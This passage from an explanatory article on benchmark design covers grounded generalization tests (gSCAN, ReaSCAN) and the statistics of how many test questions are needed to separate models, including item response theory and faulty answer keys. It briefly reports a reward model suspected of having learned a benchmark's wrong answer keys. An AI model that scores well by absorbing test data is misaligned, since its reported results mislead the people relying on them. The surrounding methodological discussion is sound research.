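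In a further experiment, the Relation Network, FiLM and TbD were trained on some of the possible arrangements of a few objects on a small grid and tested on the rest. The models needed more training examples when there were more objects and when the questions required more reasoning steps. On the learning curve, greater difficulty moves the steep part to the right, as it did for the film questions with unfamiliar combinations.

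### gSCAN and ReaSCAN: similar training size, harder commands

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, short for grounded SCAN. As in BabyAI, a model receives a command and a grid with an agent and several objects. One command is "walk to the red square cautiously", where "cautiously" means looking both ways before every step. The model sees the whole grid at once, usually six cells by six. It has to produce the complete sequence of moves, and a single wrong move makes the answer wrong.

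The training set has 367,933 examples but only about 76,000 distinct combinations of command, correct moves and target position. The remaining examples repeat these combinations with the other objects arranged differently.

On gSCAN's random split, where the test commands resemble the training commands, two quite different models score almost the same. The baseline of Ruis and colleagues scored 97.7%. It is built around an LSTM, a network that processes a command one word at a time. A graph network that passes information between the objects in the grid before choosing the moves scored 98.6%.

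In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) suspected that gSCAN was too easy. Scrambling the words of a gSCAN command doesn't change its meaning, because "square red the to walk" can only mean "walk to the red square". Most other objects in the grid don't matter either, since few could be mistaken for the target. ReaSCAN adds relative clauses, as in "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". It also adds distractors, objects chosen so that a model that misreads part of the command will go to the wrong place. Wu and colleagues trained adapted versions of both models separately on each type of command.

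| Commands | Training examples (N) | LSTM model | Graph network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gSCAN, random split | 367,933 | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 |
| ReaSCAN, no relative clause | 113,967 | 93.6% | 97.9% | 4.2 |
| ReaSCAN, one relative clause | 340,985 | 61.3% | 97.2% | 35.9 |
| ReaSCAN, two relative clauses | 549,634 | 52.8% | 96.9% | 44.1 |
| ReaSCAN, two clauses, random distractors | 569,835 | 89.8% | 98.0% | 8.2 |

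The gSCAN and one-clause training sets differ in size by only 7%. If training-set size caused the 0.9-point gap on gSCAN, the gap on one-clause commands should be similarly small, but it is 36 points. With two clauses, the models have more training data and the gap is wider still, even though extra data narrows the gap between two models that can both learn a task. The commands and distractors also changed, and they explain the wider gaps better than training-set size does.

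The last two rows of the table narrow this down further. The commands have the same structure in both, and the training sets are nearly the same size, but in the last row the extra objects are random. The LSTM model's accuracy jumps from 52.8% to 89.8%. So most of the difficulty came from objects that punish a partial reading of the command, and much less from the longer sentences. (The LSTM model's 52.8% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, but even that much noise can't account for a gap of 44.)

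Training-set size may still partly explain the second row. Commands without a relative clause are equivalent to gSCAN commands, but this training set is less than a third the size of gSCAN's, and the gap is more than four times as wide. We would expect a wider gap with less training data from a learning curve, but Wu and colleagues also generated the grids differently, so the smaller training set may not be the whole reason.

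### gSCAN's held-out splits

Ruis and colleagues designed gSCAN to check whether a model can combine familiar things in new ways. They left certain combinations out of the training set and tested the model on those, and they meant these splits, rather than the random one, to be the real test. Nearly all of these splits share one training set, so N stays the same and only the test questions change.

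*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) collected the scores of earlier models and added a Transformer with cross-modal attention, in which the processing of the command and the processing of the grid influence each other.

| What the training set leaves out | LSTM model | Graph network | Cross-modal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 97.7% | 98.6% | 99.95% |
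| Yellow squares that the command names by colour | 55.0% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5% | 80.3% | 99.3% |
| Targets to the south-west of the agent | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| A circle of size 2 as the "small" one | 35.0% | 87.3% | 99.0% |
| Pushing a square of size 3, which is heavy | 92.5% | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0% | not tested | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 33.6% | 22.2% |

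The LSTM model and the graph network differ by less than a point on the random split, but by 57 points on red squares and 52 on small circles. Some of these scores vary widely between runs. On yellow squares, the LSTM model's three runs had a standard deviation of 39 points, so a single run could have made the model look either good or very poor.

Qiu and colleagues called gSCAN nearly solved because their Transformer scored 99% or more on five of these eight splits, counting the random one. The other three remained as hard as before. The models are tied at or near zero on south-westerly targets and on "cautiously", and adding more test questions of the same kind would not rank them, however many were added. An average over all the splits would have hidden this by mixing tests that were too easy for the best models with tests too hard for all of them.

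The models failed mainly because they could not put familiar moves together in a new order, rather than because they could not find the right object. In the split with "pull" and "while spinning", Qiu and colleagues' model finished in the correct cell 88% of the time but did not move there in the correct manner. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, told a model where the target was, and it still scored 0% on south-westerly targets, 0% on "cautiously" and 23.4% on pulling while spinning.

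The "cautiously" split also shows that the total size of a training set can be misleading. Ruis and colleagues gave their LSTM model 1, 5, 10 or 50 examples of the word, along with hundreds of thousands of other examples, and it got 0%, 0.5%, 2.0% and 4.6% of the test commands right, respectively. For learning this word, N is at most 50, however large the whole dataset is. People can usually apply a new adverb after seeing it once or twice, so the split tests a useful ability, but in 2020 it was too hard to be used to compare models.

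### How much of gSCAN's data the models needed

Qiu and colleagues also asked whether the models that did well had learned to combine words or had just seen many examples. They retrained their Transformer on smaller and smaller parts of the training set. On most splits, its accuracy began to drop significantly once it had less than about 40% of the data, or roughly 144,000 examples, which is a lot for a language with about twenty words. Without cross-modal attention, the drop began at around 70%, or 252,000 examples. A training set between those two sizes would be good for comparing the two designs, because only the one without cross-modal attention would be short of data.

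Qiu and colleagues then removed one shape, one colour and one adverb from the language and generated a new training set of about 110,000 examples. The Transformer needed more than 80% of it, and they read this as further evidence of how much data such models need. Although the percentage rose, the number of examples fell from about 144,000 to about 88,000, so the smaller language did take fewer examples to learn.

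To replace the splits that had become too easy, they wrote about 260,000 new examples in which the command describes the target by its position, such as a blue square north of a red circle. Their Transformer got 94.7% on the random split but between 49.5% and 64.4% on four of the five held-out ones. On two of these four, with new relative positions, the old LSTM model beat it by 22 and 32 points. But in 2022, Sikarwar and colleagues reported at least 96.5% on all the new tests, using a Transformer with only modest changes.

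The same model did well on most of ReaSCAN's held-out splits, but scored only 27.3% on commands with one relative clause inside another. The test was at fault, because "and" and "that is" always serve the same function in the training commands but not in the test commands, so a model can't learn the difference from the training set. When Sikarwar and colleagues added some nested commands to the training set and tested on commands with one more level of nesting, accuracy was 85.6%. Someone who saw only the original score would have thought the split was a hard test with plenty of room for improvement.

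### Pretrained models

These tests are not well suited to language models already trained on much of the internet, because a held-out split only works if the researcher knows what was in the training data. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that, with models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, it is nearly impossible to rule out that the pretraining text contained the pattern a test holds out.

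The prompt can also matter more than either size. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes a test of a GPT-3 model on SCAN, the older, text-only version of gSCAN, in which commands such as "jump twice" translate directly into moves. The model got 16.7% right with a standard prompt and 99.7% with a prompt that led it through the problem in simpler steps. Some researchers conclude from such differences that the ability is fragile. The model and test questions were the same both times, so rankings on a leaderboard that mixed the two kinds of prompt would have depended on the prompts as much as on the models.

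Work on grounded tests of this kind has continued. *NeSyCoCo* (2024), for example, evaluates a system on ReaSCAN and on a version of CLEVR with unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour. Sikarwar and colleagues made an early attempt to test general-purpose language models, using a much simpler task. The model read a written description of a three-by-three grid and had to say where an object, such as the red circle, was. With 30 solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex got 95% right and GPT-3 got 65%.

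They then replaced the descriptions in the grid with invented words, so that "dax qon" stood for a red circle, and the models had to work out the meanings from the examples. This comes closer to a true held-out test, because the models would not have learned from pretraining text that "dax" means red. Codex fell to 25% and GPT-3 to 30%. Both models are long out of date, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The test also had only 20 questions, so the two scores differ by a single answer.

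## How the number of test questions limits what can be told apart

A gap of one answer out of 20, like the one between Codex and GPT-3, is clearly too small to rank two models. With 500 or 10,000 questions, it is harder to judge by eye whether a gap reflects a real difference. That depends on the size of the gap, how often the two models disagree, and how many of the questions are independent of each other.

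### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of an endless supply of questions right. On any one question its result is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of that result, meaning its average squared distance from $p$, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent results add up, so the total over $n$ questions has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$ and leaves $p(1-p)/n$. Nobody knows $p$, so researchers put the measured score $s$ in its place and take the square root:

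$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 3.7 points for GPT-4o's 77.6% on 125 BabyAI episodes, as quoted earlier, and 0.4 points for GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU's 14,079 questions. The measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

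If two models answer separate samples of questions, the variances of their scores add, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, where $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most benchmarks give every model the same questions, and models tend to get the same ones wrong. If a benchmark happens to include unusually many hard questions, the scores of any two models will usually both fall, and the difference between them will change little.

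To use this, write down a 1 for every question that only model A gets right, a −1 for every question that only B gets right, and a 0 for the rest. The average of these numbers is the gap between the scores, $\delta$. If $D$ is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{D - \delta^2}{n}}$$

Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard test for comparing two models on the same questions. It checks whether these disagreements favour one model by more than coin flips would. If A alone is right on 30 questions and B alone on 20, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five, whether the whole test has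 100 questions or 10,000.

Pairing two models' results by question requires no extra testing and reduces the number of questions needed to tell the models apart. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that the paired calculation typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15. Kotawala also shows that the calculation is easy to get wrong. In one worked example the right answer was 1,028 questions, but three of five common formulas and calculators gave 515 if the user adjusted for pairing in the obvious way.

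### How many questions a gap needs

By convention, a gap counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. If the real gap were exactly that size, the measured gap would fall short about half the time. To give the test 80% power, the usual target, the real gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\delta = 2.8 \times SE_{\text{paired}}$ and solving for $n$ gives

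$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{D - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

Telling a model that scores 80% from one that scores 81% takes about 3,900 questions if both models answer the same ones and disagree on 5% of them. If the models answered separate samples of questions, each would need about 24,600. Telling 98.0% from 98.1% takes about 39,000 shared questions if the models disagree on 0.5% of them.

Bowman and Dahl point out that the 0.1-point improvement is as large in relative terms as the 1-point improvement, since each cuts errors by 5%, from 2% to 1.9% and from 20% to 19%. They expect much of a good benchmark's future value to come from measuring such improvements among highly accurate models.

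Bowman and Dahl also write that the smaller gap requires "two orders of magnitude" more data, which is probably too pessimistic. The gap is ten times smaller, so $\delta^2$ is a hundred times smaller, and $n$ would grow a hundredfold if the models disagreed as often as before. But more accurate models have fewer chances to disagree. Two models with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can disagree on at most 3.9% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake, so the disagreement rate could not stay at 5%.

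Card and colleagues measured how agreement between models changes with accuracy, using the answers of ten leading models on GLUE, a collection of English-comprehension tests. Their fitted formula predicts that the first pair would disagree on about 12.5% of questions and the second on about 1.6%. At those rates, the first comparison would need 9,800 questions and the second 126,000, about 13 times as many. The estimate at 80% accuracy is less certain because most of the scores used to fit the formula were higher. Under either set of assumptions, few existing benchmarks are large enough for the second comparison.

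Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general formula that also covers partial credit. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. Miller uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models, but the example's assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to about 730. The example also leaves out randomness in the models' answers. If each model answers once and is simply right or wrong, the same assumptions lead to about 3,600 questions, so 1,000 is closer to a minimum than a comfortable size.

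The standard error formula gives zero when $s$ is 100%, so a perfect score needs a different calculation. If a model's true error rate is $e$, the chance that it makes no mistakes in $n$ questions is $(1-e)^n$, or roughly $\exp(-ne)$. This drops below 5% once $ne$ passes 3, so a perfect run on $n$ questions shows only that the true error rate is probably below about $3/n$. BabyAI's model completed all 512 test missions on the red-ball level, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Two models with perfect scores on that level could therefore differ by half a percentage point in true error rate.

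### The two-model example again

In the earlier example, model B needed four times as much training data as model A to reach any given error rate. The next table adds the number of test questions each model would have to answer to detect the gap with 80% power. These numbers are for models tested on separate samples of questions, which avoids having to guess how often the models disagree.

| Training examples (N) | Error of A | Error of B | Gap in points | Test questions per model (n) |
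|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9% | 97.6% | 6.7 | 190 |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 2.9 | 450 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 | 4,400 |

Near the peak of the gap, a tiny test is enough. At the flat end of the learning curves, the error of each model is close to $k/N$, and the formula simplifies to

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{k_A + k_B}{(k_B - k_A)^2} \times N \approx 0.0044\,N$$

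Ten times the training data therefore requires about ten times as many test questions to tell the models apart. On 4,400 questions, A would make about 4 mistakes and B about 18, which is roughly the smallest difference that would rarely arise by chance.

Pairing the two models' answers question by question would reduce the number of questions needed, but not enough to change the pattern. In the best case, B also gets wrong every question that A gets wrong, and with a million training examples the comparison would still need about 2,600 shared questions. A designer comparing these two models could need 32 questions or thousands, depending only on how much training data the benchmark provides.

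### How often published comparisons were too small

Card and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to language research in 2020. For each GLUE test scored by accuracy, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best model that the test could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

| Test | Questions (n) | Smallest detectable gap | Average claimed gain |
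|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The three smallest tests could not detect the gains claimed on them. The average gains on the larger tests seem big enough to detect, but they include the big early jumps from models such as BERT. Card and colleagues used the trend to predict the next improvement on each of the nine tests they studied, and on eight it was too small to detect, even on QQP with its 390,965 questions. They also estimated that only 46% of 57 published claims of improvement came from comparisons with adequate statistical power. These are estimates from a statistical fit, since most papers reported no significance test and the researchers did not have every model's answers.

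A test with too few questions can miss a real improvement, and it can also exaggerate the improvements it detects. Suppose a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, agrees with it on 90% of questions, and takes a test of 500 questions. Card and colleagues calculate a power of about 25%. The gap reaches significance only when chance inflates it, so the significant results exaggerate it by a factor of 1.9 on average, to about 4 points, and occasionally favour the wrong model. With 2,000 questions, the power would be close to 80% and the exaggeration only about 10%.

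Larger benchmarks have not solved the problem, because the leading models' scores are now closer together. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions. Kotawala checked the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten and found that four had gaps too small for a benchmark of that size to detect with 80% power. The same was true of 11 of the 40 Open LLM Leaderboard pairs. In one of these, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B were 0.46 points apart on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. That gap just passed one version of the significance test and just failed another, and the benchmark had about half the questions needed for 80% power.

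In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 claims from the same leaderboard that a model is better than the one ranked directly below it, and found that 391 lacked statistical support. This result is much worse than Kotawala's, but the two are compatible because most of Kotawala's 40 pairs were more than 5 points apart, while neighbours on a long leaderboard may differ by a few answers.

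Yang and Chen worry mainly that a company may test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. If ten versions were equally good and the random errors in their scores were independent, the best score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Versions of one model usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but outsiders don't know how similar the versions are or how many were tested.

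Tests without a simple right answer have the same weakness. When a language model grades the answers from 0 to 5, the smallest difference that existing benchmarks can detect is between 0.41 and 1.24 points, according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026). The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points, which is below that range.

### When questions share a source

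All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one text or picture (CLEVR has almost nine per picture), and a model that misreads it may get all of them wrong. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to calculate standard errors with and without an adjustment for this. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times as large. DROP therefore measured the models only about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would have.

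A rule from survey research describes the loss. If each source supplies $m$ questions, and results on questions from the same source have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0$ nothing is lost, and with $\rho = 1$ each source counts as a single question.

Qiu (2026) measured the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by drawing thousands of small tests from existing benchmarks. One of these, GSM-Symbolic, makes school maths problems by putting new names and numbers into fixed templates. On tests of 100 problems, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The correlation between results on problems from the same template was about 0.74,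 so by the rule the 100 problems from ten templates were worth about 13 independent ones. The ordinary error bars were equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time instead of 95%.

Drawing questions from shared sources does not always reduce precision so much. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project resemble each other far less than problems from the same template. Forty tasks from two projects gave about the same precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Taking five tasks from each of eight projects was slightly more precise than choosing 40 at random, because it kept the mix of projects steadier. Generating questions by program, as in bAbI, CLEVR and gSCAN, lets a designer raise $n$ with little effort, but the extra questions add little if they are variants of existing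 ones.

### Tests with a hundred questions or fewer

The usual error bar, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that an average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few questions, the approximation is poor. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. Error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

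The failure is obvious for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an error bar of zero width, as if its true score were certainly 100%, and a model that gets 19 out of 20 has one that extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, each of which takes a line or two of code. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. These methods describe the uncertainty correctly but do not reduce it, so telling apart two models whose intervals overlap heavily still requires more questions. Small tests written by experts, which are becoming more common, are therefore harder to use for close comparisons.

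*A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) shows how little a small test of language grounding can establish. Its dataset has 258 pairs, each consisting of a photograph, usually of a room at home, and an instruction in Persian. The model has to write a plan for carrying out the instruction, or recognise that it is impossible. The paper uses 99 pairs as the test set and 39 others for an ablation, which adds the parts of a system one by one to see what each contributes.

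The 39 items were enough to detect the largest effect, which came from putting similar solved examples in the prompt. This beat the plain system in all 14 comparisons by more than chance could explain. None of the finer additions, such as more examples, step-by-step reasoning or a helper that asks clarifying questions, made a difference distinguishable from noise. Adding more items of the same kind would not have shown whether the helper works, because none of the 39 instructions was ambiguous.

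Those results used a score that gives partial credit for each step of the plan. When a language model judged each plan as right or wrong, none of the 36 comparisons reached significance. The best system got about 18 of 39 plans right and the plain one about 8, but even that gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the 99 test items, the plain system scored 21.2% and the two best ones 25.3% and 28.3%, differences that are also consistent with noise. If two systems disagree on a fifth of the items, a right-or-wrong test with 99 items has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 12 points.

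The partial-credit score easily detected the gap on the same 99 items. Getting more information from each answer can therefore partly make up for having few questions, provided that the finer score measures the right thing. Pourasghari and colleagues found that the partial-credit score matched human ratings at least as well as the judge did. However, it compares each plan with a reference plan, and the better systems' prompts contained other reference plans, so part of their gain may come from imitating the style.

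### How many tasks a suite needs

Researchers often average results over a suite of tasks. The number of tasks then limits what the average can show, however precisely they measure each one. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and game characters from recorded behaviour. The full suite for movement and robotics had 57 datasets, and each dataset's score came from 100 episodes. The researchers then drew thousands of random smaller suites and checked whether the same algorithm still came first.

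| Datasets in the suite | Suites with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

A well-known earlier paper used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for such tasks, so these sizes are realistic. The winner may change more often on 57 new datasets than the table suggests, because each smaller suite is part of the full one. A suite of 25, for example, contains almost half of the datasets it is compared with.

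Someone could also choose datasets to favor a particular algorithm. For each of three algorithms, the random draws included a suite of 10 or 12 datasets that ranked it clearly first. Adding more datasets of one kind would not fully solve the problem, because rankings from datasets with different origins, such as human demonstrations and scripted controllers, agreed less than rankings from random groups of the same sizes. Results on bAbI's 20 tasks also depended on which tasks were included, since EntNet's whole lead over the next-best model came from a single task.

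### What repeated runs fix

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from using one sample of questions rather than another. Averaging over several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

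Suppose two models have no prediction noise, so each gives the same answers every time it takes a test of 100 true-or-false questions. If one gets 50 right and the other 52, every repeat will show the same 2-point lead, but a fresh set of 100 questions could easily reverse it. Error bars based only on repeated runs would be zero here. They are appropriate only if the questions on the test are the only ones that matter, as with a list of specific unsolved problems.

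Still, averaging is often worth the extra runs. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that prediction noise usually accounts for most of the noise that remains after pairing. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half of them must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant with one run each and no pairing. Pairing lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and pairing and averaging together lower it to 2 to 4. Wang's figures come from tests with right-or-wrong answers and don't account for questions that share a source.

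Miller considers a single model whose chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running each question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance in the model's score, running it four times removes half, and no number of runs removes more than two thirds. The remaining third is data noise, which only more questions can reduce.

On a true-or-false test with the same spread of difficulty, Miller shows that switching off the randomness, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, triples the variance between questions, because a 60% chance of success becomes a certain success and a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. The total variance is then the same as for one ordinary run, and repeating the test can no longer lower it.

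When models learn from the benchmark's own data, researchers also repeat the training from different random starting points. The repeats show how much the results of one training setup vary, but not whether the setup was good. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset in the control experiments, changing the algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, affected the results more than changing the random starting point. Omi and colleagues conclude that extra repeats cannot make up for a poor search for settings, and that a search of 25 to 50 trials is a useful compromise.

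## Why adding easy questions does not separate strong models

The formulas for test-set size treat questions as interchangeable, but some questions help rank two models far more than others. If both models almost always answer a question correctly, their results on it will nearly always match, whichever model is better. These questions are also the easiest to add, because a designer who collects more material of the same sort mostly gets questions that strong models can already answer.

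### How much one question can reveal

Item response theory (IRT) puts a number on this. It comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities, and it uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply its two-parameter version to language models. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

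$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.

For a small increase in ability, $P$ rises at a rate of $aP(1-P)$ per unit. The result on a single question also varies by chance, with variance $P(1-P)$. The information that the question carries is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

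$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

The information from independent questions adds up, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. A question provides the most information, $a^2/4$, when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

| Chance of a correct answer (P) | Information if a = 1 | Questions needed to match one at 50% |
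|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

Suppose two models are half a unit of ability apart and every question has $a = 1$. On questions whose difficulty is midway between their abilities, they score 56.2% and 43.8%, and detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 250 questions. On much easier questions, where they score 99.2% and 98.7%, detecting it with the same power takes about 6,400.

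Adding 2,250 of the easy questions to the 250 well-matched ones makes the test ten times as long but widens the gap between the models only from 2.8 standard errors to 3.3. Adding about 90 well-matched questions instead would widen it just as much. The easy questions also shrink the gap in the published score from 12.4 points to 1.7, so the models look almost tied.

The formula is symmetrical, so a question that models get right 1% of the time is as uninformative as one they get right 99% of the time. A question's usefulness therefore depends on the models being tested. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the formula to the results of 102 language models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and then simulated a model that improves steadily over 50 stages of training. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very hard by the end.

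Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. On 1,685 questions (8%), every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. The models ranged from very small to the leading ones of 2026, so the share would presumably be much higher among strong models alone. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) supports this guess, finding that questions with almost no information were most common for models at the extremes of ability, including the strongest.

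The two-parameter formula makes the simplifying assumption that the stronger model has the better chance on every question with the same $a$ and $b$. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models also differ systematically in which questions favour them, so a question that is easy for most strong models can still expose a weakness in one of them.

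### Wrong answer keys

Many of the questions that strong models still miss are faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program accepting "4" but rejecting "4.00".

Suppose a share $w$ of the questions is faulty and no model gets credit for them. A model that answers a share $p$ of the sound questions correctly then scores $(1-w)p$. The highest possible score is $1-w$, and the gap between two models is also multiplied by $1-w$. With $w = 6.5\%$, models that answer 99% and 97% of the sound questions correctly score 92.6% and 90.7%.

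Faulty questions shrink the gap between models only slightly, but they make the remaining room for improvement look much larger than it is. They cause about a quarter of the recorded failures for a model that gets 80% of the sound questions right, and 87% for a model that gets 99% of them right.

The 6.5% is realistic. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred AI model, cites estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors and that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten standard test sets. In ArabicMMLU, faulty answer keys limit the achievable score to about 96%. The report describes an audit of 15 Arabic test sets that removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%). The share removed ranged from 0.6% on a test about culture to 18.2% on a medical one. The audit examined only questions that at least one strong model got wrong, so it would have missed any faulty key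 that matched every strong model's answer.

Wrong answer keys can also push a ranking in the wrong direction, because a stronger model can lose points to a weaker one on those questions. Land and Bikel looked for questions where stronger models were less likely to match the key. They fitted each question twice, once assuming that an extremely strong model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would, and flagged the question if the second version fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys, according to a language model that weighed several other models' judgements.

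A model may even score higher for having seen the faulty answer keys. One reward model (a model trained to judge other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the detected wrong keys, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suspect that it had learned from the benchmark's data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but one cannot tell which from its answers alone.

### What happens to the gaps after a correction

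In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks. They repaired or removed faulty questions and replaced faulty grading. The table shows scores before and after these changes for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
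| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |

On HLE-Physics and CritPt, the corrections more than doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, as one would expect if faulty questions had been hiding a real difference. But on PHYBench, the corrections erased Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol. PHYBench's grading program had given no credit for some correct formulas written in a different form from the answer key, such as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ instead of $\sqrt{6}P/18$, so the gap may have depended largely on how each model wrote its formulas.

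The before and after scores mostly come from different sets of questions. For HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removing questions from that group helps GPT-5.6-Sol more than its rivals. CMT-Benchmark allows the cleanest comparison because it kept 49 of its 50 questions and the same grading method. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 on that benchmark fell from 7.5 points to 2, or one question.

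Removing faulty questions can leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model flagged 125 medical questions. Removing them raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two models that had been tied. If every model gets a faulty question wrong, removing it raises all the scores together.

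### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented case, has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real code, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and leaving out the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

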